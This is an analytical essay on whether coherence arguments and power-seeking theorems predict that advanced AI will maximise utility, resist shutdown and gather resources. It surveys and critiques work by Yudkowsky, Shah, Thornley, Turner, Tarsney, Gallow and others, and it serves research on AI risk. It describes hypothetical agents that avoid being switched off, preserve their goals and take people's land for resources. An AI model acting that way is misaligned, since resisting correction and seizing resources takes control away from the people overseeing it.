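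Suppose two buildings each have a storeroom. The first storeroom's door opens from both sides, while the second's locks behind anyone who enters. A robot that goes in and stays there has the same history in both buildings, but it has broken the instruction only in the second. Any reward based on the history alone must be the same in both cases.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for any modal task and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way the task does. If the task really depends on what is possible, no single ordinary reward does this in every environment. A designer who knows the second building can penalise entering the storeroom, but in an unfamiliar building the designer would first have to find out which doors lock.

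A record of the past does not solve this problem, because the robot's history is the same in both buildings. The instruction is not a preference over histories, so it falls outside Bowling and colleagues' framework, and their axioms do not apply to it. We could make it fit by adding facts about doors to the description of outcomes, just as Maurice's case was handled by distinguishing two kinds of "home".

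Designers have good reason to want such instructions. Skalse and Abate suggest that a robot trained in a simulator should avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one. This would leave a margin for error if the simulator understates the risks.

### Adding memory to the state

When a preference depends on the past, both Bowling and colleagues and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding the relevant part of the past to the state. For the sweeping and mopping task, this is the previous action. For the agent with a square-root utility, it is the total so far, G, and the reward for gaining g is then √(G + g) − √G. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds such a running quantity, called a stock, so that an agent can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a range.

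Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent and sends it rewards. The designer could then keep the record, but the agent may also need its own. For example, an agent that has to choose the opposite of its first reward must remember what that reward was.

Memory also makes learning harder. If the state of the two-room cleaning robot includes its last ten actions, the number of states grows from 2 to 2,048. With the last twenty actions, it grows to about 2 million. A simple algorithm that learns a separate value for each state has to visit every state repeatedly. Algorithms that generalise between similar states need less experience, but they still have to learn which past actions matter.

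A short summary of the past is often enough. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for an agent whose preferences depend on such a summary, which a fixed rule updates at every step. One axiom, dynamic consistency, applies to two plans that begin with the same choice. If the agent would rank the rest of the first plan at least as high as the rest of the second whatever state comes next, it must rank the first plan at least as high now.

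A Markov reward is one of many ways to specify a goal. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them. In this comparison, one is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state.

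Reward machines, linear temporal logic and limit-average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot. Linear temporal logic scores a policy by the probability that its history makes a formula true, such as "the robot eventually reaches the charger". Limit-average reward scores a policy only by its long-run average reward per step. Subramani and colleagues found some methods that can express everything the methods below them in the comparison can, but they suspect that nobody can optimise these efficiently in general.

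These limits also affect systems that learn a reward from people's judgements, because most of them assume a Markov reward. If people's preferences depend on something the state leaves out, the learned reward will be wrong, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

With unlimited memory, the state is the whole history. Memorylessness forbids an agent from ranking the same futures differently after different pasts, but each state now has only one past, so this no longer rules anything out. Every utility function on histories can be written as a sum of Markov rewards. This includes the indicator utility function, so every deterministic policy is again the best one for some reward.

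If the reward may depend only on the second choice, the behaviour of the agent that chooses the opposite of its first reward is optimal only if both choices earn the same. If the state also includes one bit recording the first reward, then for each of the four policies in the table, some reward function makes it the only optimal policy.

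## Whether avoiding bad trades forces an agent to maximise utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms describe a kind of preference but do not imply that a real system will have it. The coherence argument is meant to fill this gap. It starts from the observation that agents with inconsistent preferences lose things they want, as the agent that traded fruit in a circle lost its pennies. Its conclusion is a prediction that machines nobody has built yet will have the kind of preference the axioms describe.

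### The argument in four steps

1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser will follow dominated strategies, plans for which another available plan is never worse and sometimes better by its own preferences.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So these systems will act as expected-utility maximisers.
4. Expected-utility maximisers gather resources, protect their goals and resist being switched off, so these systems will be dangerous.

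Omohundro gave an early version of the argument. The best-known version is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set it out at length in 2019. Yudkowsky argues that if an agent has settled which things it prefers to which, and never needlessly gives up something it wants when making trade-offs, we can view it as assigning consistent numerical utilities to everything it wants. He does not claim that logic dictates what an agent should want, so it may prefer some apples to others.

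One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator with a limited budget. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the hospital pays for a treatment that costs $500,000 for each life it saves and turns down another that costs $100,000. Moving $500,000 from the first to the second would save five lives instead of one. If the hospital can expand or cut each treatment in small steps, it can avoid this kind of waste only by funding everything below some price per life and nothing above it. It then acts as if it had put a price on a life, even if the administrator would refuse to name one.

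Yudkowsky limits the second step to agents that have been under strong and general pressure to perform well. In an older note, he gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival would have been under such pressure. The exception he had in mind was a system that gets its power from running known algorithms on a lot of hardware, and that its developers somehow prevent from improving itself.

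### Shah on the step from maximising to danger

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. The indicator utility function makes the third step true of every agent, including harmless ones. Besides the twitching robot, Shah mentions an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A" and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. There is no particular way to exploit these agents, and it is hard to say that they prefer anything.

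One answer is that such agents are not intelligent. Shah replies that an agent could contain a part that predicts the future very accurately and still choose its actions without using those predictions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but this is a fact about the people who build AI and does not follow from any theorem about rational choice.

Shah also questions the common claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. If a designer means to assign 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong and the worst result is a stubbed toe. Disaster becomes plausible when the error concerns a broad concept, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality. Shah does expect an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be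 goal-directed most of the time, because a function somebody has written down must be fairly simple.

In a later comment, Shah imagined a world without chance, in which an AI could predict everything exactly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But the independence and continuity axioms concern lotteries, so in that world they would have almost nothing to apply to, and the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be very strange if such a ranking alone implied a catastrophe.

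Shah regards the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to shorten a description. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so describing an agent's choices pair by pair takes 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of ten is enough. Lotteries over those outcomes form infinitely many pairs, but under the axioms ten numbers, one for each outcome, still describe all the agent's choices. Whether the agent is dangerous depends on what those numbers are, and the theorem does not restrict them.

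Shah still thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, and he worries about them. He concludes only that coherence does not imply danger without further assumptions about the world or the utility function.

### What the theorems cover

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the results that AI safety writers had cited in support of the first step and argues that none of them establishes it.

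| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
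| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any limit on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that avoiding bad trades forces an agent to maximise utility. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 6 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, taking nothing is worth 0 and 10, and wearing a heavy coat is worth 5 and 3. The umbrella is better than the coat whether or not it rains, so no probability of rain makes the coat the best choice. The umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 50%, and taking nothing is best if it is below. An agent that avoids dominated options therefore chooses as if it assigned a probability to rain. But the example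 assigns a number to every result, which assumes that the agent can compare any two results.

Thornley finds the same gap in a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tries to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. Omohundro shows that preferences should not be circular, then treats them as a full ranking. But an agent can prefer A to B and have no view on how C compares with either. Its preferences are then not circular, but they don't rank all three options.

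Philosophers have also defended the axioms one at a time with money pumps, most thoroughly in a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson. These arguments do involve losses, but they are not theorems, because they rely on assumptions about how an agent will choose when it faces a series of offers. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they would not apply to advanced AI systems with incomplete preferences.

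### A gap in the ranking

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Thornley tests for the difference by improving one option slightly. Somebody who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Somebody who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when a dollar is added to the egg. If they have to pick one, an arbitrary choice doesn't mean they consider the two equally good.

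Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but does not rank B against either. It starts with A and knows that two offers are coming. First it can swap A for B, and if it does, it can then swap B for A−. It has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both. It would then have the egg without the dollar, though it could have kept the egg and the dollar by refusing the first offer. Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997.

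The fruit agent's preferences required it to make every trade. This agent's preferences allow the trades but don't require them, so it can follow a rule Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent may keep the album but may not accept A−. An agent that started with the album and never had the option of A could accept A−, because it would lose nothing by its own preferences.

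Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to choose an option it likes less, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the agent turned down X earlier and now has to choose between Z and Y, which is worse than X. The rule forbids Y. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, both remaining options would be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down X to face that choice.

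Thornley's agent therefore avoids the loss, although its preferences are incomplete and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not apply to them. Whether it maximises utility in some other sense depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose that whenever the agent faces only a single choice between the album and the egg, it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, whether or not the egg comes with the dollar. If outcomes are objects, the album must have the same utility as both A and A−, which is impossible because A has a higher utility than A−. If outcomes are whole histories, the rule and a fixed way of making the choices it leaves open together form an ordinary policy, and an indicator utility function fits it.

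This may explain why Bales (2023), in a footnote in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed for one purpose, predicting how advanced AI will behave. Bales defines preferences as dispositions to choose and does not argue for the suspicion at length. Thornley asks a different question, whether such a system will really decide by maximising expected utility.

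A critical reply to *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and concern agents that act with a certain kind of coherence. This complaint has some force, but it is mostly about wording. The reply also says that completeness seems quite reasonable, but that is a weak reason to expect it in a trained system, since Thornley has described an agent that lacks complete preferences and still avoids bad trades.

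### Starting from resources

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had defended the first step before Thornley wrote. He argues that critics who focus on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem have the wrong theorem, and that the relevant ones, such as the complete class theorem and Savage's, do not take the agent's probabilities as given. He says their general message is that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser under some model of the world or throws away resources.

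A resource here is something the system generally wants more of, if only to exchange it for other things. We can then infer the system's other preferences from what it gives up: if it gives up resources to get from Y to X, it prefers X to Y. If it could have reached the same outcome with fewer resources in every possible case, it has wasted resources and is not a maximiser. On this view, the fruit agent has wasted money even if it likes round trips, because it ends up with the same apple and three fewer pennies.

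Wentworth therefore considers it misleading to claim that all behaviour maximises utility. That claim is true only if we define resources and outcomes trivially. If we take a bacterium's resource to be energy, the theorems have consequences for how it should swim in search of food, and an experiment could show that it doesn't swim that way.

Shah accepted that the theorems have content if there are resources and the agent has no preferences about how it uses them, but objected that people making abstract arguments about AI risk rely on this assumption without stating or defending it. The two ended up close to agreement. Wentworth conceded that people already have useful information-processing tools that are probably not worth modelling as maximisers, and Shah conceded that the resources in a particular system are often obvious.

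Wentworth also points out that an idealised financial market wastes nothing, yet in general does not act like a single expected-utility maximiser. The theorems go wrong here because they assume that the system has no relevant internal state, such as a record of who owns what. They also go wrong for a bookmaker who receives private tips and changes the odds for reasons outsiders cannot see. Wentworth suspects that the right theorem has yet to be found, and that it will describe a market of maximisers rather than a single maximiser.

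For example, suppose a committee has two members. One values A at 3, A− at 2 and B at 1, and the other values them at 2, 1 and 3. The committee swaps only when both members gain, so it never moves to something both like less. It will exchange A− for A, but it will not exchange B for A or A−, or either of them for B, because one member would lose. No utility function on the three options fits this behaviour, since B would again have to equal both A and A−, and A must have higher utility than A−. The committee behaves like an agent with incomplete preferences, and it avoids the loss without Thornley's rule because each member has a veto.

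### Whether consistency is worth the cost

Even if every violation of the axioms exposed an agent to losses, the argument's second step, that advanced AI will avoid all such losses, could fail. Bales doubts this step because protection against the losses is less useful than it looks and has drawbacks.

Circular preferences lose an agent money only if somebody exploits them, and that person has to know about them, want to use them and have the right goods. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, people who don't own any can't exploit them. People also rarely take advantage of each other by arranging trades in a circle. They more often lie, make threats or use their greater knowledge of the stock market, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against these. A developer with limited time might protect a system's money better by teaching it finance than by checking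 its preferences for circles.

If an agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, no feasible computer could maximise expected utility exactly. The same limit applies to an agent that merely behaves as if it maximises, because it would have to solve the same problem. Bales does not treat this as a decisive objection, because a system might come close to maximising with methods that need less computation.

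The third cost bears on Omohundro's picture of an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is about to train a successor without circular preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see that trade as a loss, which gives it a reason to leave the circular preferences in place.

Bales also points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, even though they operate under fierce competition and such votes can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular even though no member's are. Humans also violate the axioms, whereas researchers have found that many other animals come close to satisfying them, possibly because a more detailed picture of the world gives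 a mind more opportunities to contradict itself. Bales presents both points as suggestive, which seems right. Circular votes may do boards little harm because hardly anyone can offer them X, Y and Z in the damaging order.

The first step also has a gap unrelated to completeness. Nobody has found a series of trades that inflicts a guaranteed loss on an agent merely for violating continuity. The closest argument concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and will pay the same to avoid a 0.1% or 0.00001% risk. This looks odd, but the agent gets something for its penny each time. An AI that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people might behave like this. A swindler who promised it infinite value for £100 would not necessarily succeed, because the AI would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could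 do more elsewhere.

Bales's last objection is that expected utility theory restricts neither an agent's utilities nor its probabilities. Limiting the utilities alone is not enough to predict what the agent will do. An agent that cares only about money and hands its wallet to a stranger still maximises expected utility if it is sure that the stranger will return the wallet with twice as much in it. To predict its behaviour, we need evidence about what it wants and a reason to think that its beliefs are sensible.

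Bales concludes that the argument fails as it stands but that a weaker version may hold. Pressure to perform well could push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet or where people could easily exploit them. Bales suggests dropping continuity or keeping it as a simplifying assumption, and using expected utility alongside other models of advanced AI.

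### Coherence as a force

Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends this weaker kind of claim. Shah showed that coherence does not logically rule out any behaviour, but forecasting only requires judging which behaviour is more likely. Whether a system is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an outsider can invent a utility function for it.

Grace describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The assistant might like this exact sequence of purchases, or like agreeing with salespeople. But if it wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it is wasting money it would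 rather keep and has a reason to change.

Pressure to become consistent could come from the agent itself, from the people or processes that produce it, or from competition with more consistent agents. Grace expects this pressure to make the agent's existing preferences more consistent, not to replace them. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is likely to settle on about twelve, and unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. A consistent agent also wastes less effort, whereas a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has the opposite plan makes little progress. Grace concludes that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed, and so at least slightly more dangerous.

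Grace does not know how strong this force is. People still make the choices that Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years under it. A thing without preferences may not be subject to it at all, and AI Impacts limits its summary of the argument to systems that are already somewhat goal-directed. Grace also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, and Bales's case of the successor gives a reason to doubt that it always should.

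The argument depends on the agent having internal preferences that we can distinguish from its behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to settle the argument and drive off. A commenter objected that nobody knows enough about cognition to identify preferences without looking at behaviour, which would bring back Shah's objection. The example partly answers this, because the difference between the couples eventually shows up in behaviour, and an observer who can wait or change the circumstances may be able to detect it.

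### From hypothetical choices to observed ones

Alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that coherence is hard even to define when applied to an agent's behaviour. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment between lotteries with known probabilities, including many choices it will never face. Real behaviour unfolds over time, and the agent has to guess the probabilities.

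Yudkowsky treats paying to travel in a circle as an example of incoherence. Like the fruit trades, such a trip is inconsistent only if the agent has preferences over places rather than whole journeys. Ngo points out that no theorem requires an agent to care only about where it is.

People often care about more than the state of the world at one time. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment may not show whether this has happened, since records can be lost or false. Shah suggested another example to Ngo, a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

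Limiting preferences to states rules out little behaviour. An agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything, and if we can't see an agent's beliefs, some strange set of beliefs will justify whatever it did. Fine individuation is also a problem here, because an agent that completes a round trip is slightly older and has new memories, so it is not in exactly the same state as before.

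To make a substantive claim, Ngo would have to describe outcomes by the features people find important, assume reasonable beliefs, and exclude both agents that are indifferent to too much and goals that are spread over time. None of these conditions comes from a theorem. Ngo therefore prefers to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.

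Wei Dai replied that the first condition can be made less arbitrary by counting two histories as the same outcome if no process likely to shape agents in our world, such as evolution or a training run, would distinguish between them. No such process would distinguish between a robot that twitches according to one list of random numbers and a robot that follows another list. The twitching robot's indicator function would have to distinguish between these lists, so Dai's definition excludes it. This is a real restriction, although it does not deal with indifference.

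### The exchange of 2026

In 2026, Yudkowsky replied to Shah about the fruit agent's circular preferences in a comment below the 2018 essay. He argued that Shah's objection had missed the argument entirely. In his view, nearly any training environment that scores later results will give low scores to strategies that run in circles, and evolution does the same to animals. An agent could in principle have an overriding preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. Yudkowsky cited a recent security incident as a sign that trained systems pursue results effectively and do not act on such preferences.

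In a reply, one commenter divided the argument for danger into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, meaning what eventually happens in the world and not how the agent behaves on the way. The second is that such an agent, if highly capable, will seek resources and resist interference. The commenter took Shah's point to be that the second part is not enough, and thought Yudkowsky's remarks about training were a perfectly good argument for the first. Developers train models on results, for instance by having a program check whether the final answer is correct. The commenter strongly expected future AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees it, and the exceptions might be useful to people trying to make AI safe.

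The same commenter imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market. None of them cares about finishing with the most play money; they want the prices to show numbers they find funny, so they leave many easy profits untaken. Another participant answered that these pupils would soon run out of money, and anyone who traded consistently would come to dominate the market. Competition is supposed to produce coherence in this way, but it would do so here only if at least one pupil traded for profit and the others lost enough money on the joke to be driven out.

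The participants disagreed partly about what "coherence arguments" meant. Some used the term for the whole case, including the claims about training, and found the title of Shah's essay misleading. Others used it only for the step from caring about outcomes to maximising utility. The reply to Yudkowsky seems correct on the substance. A claim about which behaviour training rewards can be good evidence, but only about particular training methods, and it could have turned out differently.

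Whether training discourages trading in a circle also depends on what the scores measure. Suppose training scores the fruit agent on the fruit and pennies it has at the end. An agent that trades in a circle finishes three pennies behind one that keeps its apple, so training will discourage circles. But suppose a grader also reads the record of each trade and gives five points for asking the owner's permission first. If each penny counts as one point, an agent that asks before all three trades gains fifteen points and loses three. Such training can strengthen a preference about how the agent acts, even when acting that way costs money, and some designers want an AI to have such preferences.

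Training also corrects only the losses that occur during training. If nobody offers the agent fruit then, circular preferences about fruit will not lower its score.

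## Predicting power-seeking from unknown utility functions

Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. One way to test the thesis without knowing what a future system will want is to give an agent a random utility function and calculate what it would probably do. The result depends heavily on what the random utilities are assigned to.

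### One end state against three

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it chooses the kitchen, the hall or the cellar and remains there. If we draw a utility for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four require staying on, so a robot that maximises utility stays on with probability 3/4.

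The calculation assumes only that each end state is equally likely to get the highest utility. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, and the draws need not be independent. Any four different utilities, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these a room gets the 10.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general results of this kind for Markov decision processes in which reward depends only on the state. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

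POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot about to choose between three rooms has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

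Their theorems count permutations, as in the example with 24 assignments. One action offers at least as many options as another if, after some relabelling of states, everything the agent could do after the second action is also possible after the first. If the agent also has no other way to reach the states on either branch, the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations of any reward function as the second. The proof pairs permutations by swapping the rewards of states on the smaller branch with those of the matching states on the larger one, which turns any reward function that favours the smaller branch into one that favours the larger.

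Turner and Prasad Tadepalli obtained stronger results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a small environment with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can stay indefinitely, avoiding shutdown gives the best long-run average reward for at least three-quarters of the permutations. They suggest perhaps only one in a million reward functions on states would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

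More POWER does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with 2/3, where the second is the better choice with probability 2/3. The first state leads to every end state that the second does, plus one more, but it is a detour for an agent that wants one of the shared end states. They caution that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. The claim that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

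### When utility covers the agent's own actions

The tendency to stay on can disappear when outcomes are full histories of actions and observations. Suppose that after its first choice, the robot sends its motors the command "kitchen", "hall" or "cellar", even if it is off and the command has no effect. Three histories then begin with switching off and three with staying on. If each of the six gets its own random utility, the best one begins with staying on with probability 1/2. Staying on still gives the robot control over where it ends up, but random utilities make the difference between two useless commands as important as the difference between two rooms.

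Turner later compared these ways of assigning utility and found that the gap widens with time. Suppose the robot sends ten commands, each of which moves it to a room of its choice if it is on:

| What gets a random utility | Possibilities after switching off | Possibilities after staying on | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end state | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| The sequence of observations | 1 | 59,049 | 99.998% |
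| The sequence of actions and observations | 59,049 | 59,049 | 50% |

When utilities over actions and observations are random, optimal behaviour has no predictable pattern and looks much like the twitching robot's. Once we stop utility from depending on the robot's own actions, we can predict that the robot stays on.

The 50% figure also depends on modelling a switched-off robot as still choosing commands. If the robot takes no actions once it is off, only one history begins with switching off, and the tendency returns even when utility is defined over full histories.

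### Power as a range of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that utility is a sum of rewards and studies finite decision trees with a utility for each final outcome. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, no range of utility functions is left out, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes.

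On this account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. If option A offers every lottery that option B does and some others, a random agent is more likely to choose A. If A extends B's range in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1. For example, suppose B gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while A also lets the agent move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three outcomes has an expected utility of 0.5 from B and 0.6 from A. To get A, it would accept a risk of almost one in six that the attempt fails and leaves it with the worst outcome.

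Tarsney also considers versions in which A need only contain a relabelled copy of B's lotteries. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose A as B, and strictly more likely if the copy lies entirely inside A's range.

Survival usually counts as power under these definitions because an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. This requires "destroyed" and "survived but did nothing" to lead to the same outcomes. If outcomes are individuated finely enough to distinguish the two cases, the lotteries available after survival no longer include the one available after destruction.

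Many options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out and face equal chances of the other three, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 5/6 from making a good one more likely. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 from making the good one more likely. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each type is, which Tarsney's three conditions don't specify. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of decision trees can avoid this problem.

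Tarsney therefore concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because every other option is limited by comparison. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, it may be little help in predicting what they will do.

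### Single acts and whole plans

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives random desires to an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Sia's desires for different outcomes are independent, with the same average and a symmetric spread around it. Gallow counts the act Sia chose as part of the outcome, because if Sia is calculating digits of π and could take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms, we shouldn't rule out in advance that it would rather keep calculating.

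Under these assumptions, Gallow proves that in any one-off decision Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. This is consistent with the 3/4, because switching off beats each of the kitchen, the hall and the cellar half the time, but beats all three only a quarter of the time. When decisions come in sequence, however, Gallow finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival or resources, although the two biases may favour the same choice in a particular decision.

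Sia is also biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose her desires have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The expected utility of an act with only one possible outcome also has a standard deviation of 1, but for a coin toss between two outcomes it is 0.71, because high and low draws partly cancel out. With three or more acts available, the one with the widest spread is the most likely to be the best and also the most likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, that act has a 38% chance of being chosen, compared with 33% and 29% for the others.

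This bias can work against survival, because a new and disruptive agent may leave more to chance if it survives than if it dies. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision, and asked critics which probability distribution over desires they would use instead. The question is fair, since every result of this kind depends on such a distribution.

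Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving current desires, as Bostrom and Omohundro predicted. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues instead that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

### Resources that can only help

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) make a prediction without assuming that the agent's goals are random. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states. Resources determine which actions are available, and having more resources never removes an action. Extra resources therefore can't reduce the utility the agent can achieve, and they increase it if the best plan needs them.

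Suppose a robot cares only about a workshop, and people live in a garden. The robot could spend two spare units of energy covering the garden with solar panels that later return five. This never lowers its utility, and raises it if the workshop can use the extra three. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent will not leave people alone unless its utility function places value on the state of the regions they occupy. An agent indifferent to those regions would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force.

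The prediction depends on assuming that resources only add options and that utility depends on the final outcome, not on how the agent got its resources. The model therefore excludes a robot that dislikes taking other people's land. Gallow points out that something can be useful to have but not worth what it takes to get. For example, a billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to make that much. The solar panels avoid this objection because they repay what it takes to get them. How often real opportunities do the same is an empirical question.

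### From random goals to trained ones

None of these results describes how a real system gets its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that we learn little about how an agent will behave by permuting its utilities across outcomes. Thorstad gives the example of preferring to help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations in which a crime ranks highest, but hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one. Similarly, a system that can learn values, even imperfectly, doesn't get them by permuting utilities.

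Thorstad also shows that the counting is easy to manipulate. Replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten end states and there are still three rooms, the best end state is in Dreamland with probability 10/13, or about 77%. Either designers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would value all ten dreams about equally. If it values them exactly equally, the probability falls back to 1/4. We then can't conclude anything from the number of states until we know which differences between them the agent cares about.

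One reply is that realistic goals favour survival more than random ones do. Turner accepts that most permutations of a practical objective are implausible, because designers reward a few observable features rather than setting a separate number for every state. Consider a game-playing agent rewarded for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent has to stay in the game to collect that resource. Few designers would want an agent whose weights are all negative, since it would throw its resources away and have no reason to survive. This is a better argument than counting permutations, but its conclusion depends on what designers choose to reward, and they could also reward an agent for stopping when told to.

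Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* also starts from a filtered set of utility functions. It calls a class of policies convergent if, intuitively, at least 90% of the functions in the set seem to favour it. This definition is more realistic, but it replaces the proof with a judgement about which functions belong in the set and which policies they favour.

Tarsney makes a more modest argument from the random-agent results. If agents seek power by default, developers may struggle to be confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency, and even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has it would be alarming. This argument doesn't require trained goals to be random, but it does require alignment to be difficult, and Tarsney is undecided about whether it is.

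Thorstad is more optimistic, partly because language models understand moral instructions well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to speed up research by giving everybody tumours. That is weak evidence about what an agent would do, since the model loses nothing by refusing in conversation. Thorstad's point about scale is stronger. Many people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still want to rule the world. The kind of power these theorems describe would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

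To predict what a trained robot will do, we need to know how likely training is to produce each utility function. If training has a 90% chance of producing one that ranks being switched off as the best end state, the robot has a 10% chance of staying on, whether the house has three rooms or a thousand.

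## Testing whether a utility function explains a system's behaviour

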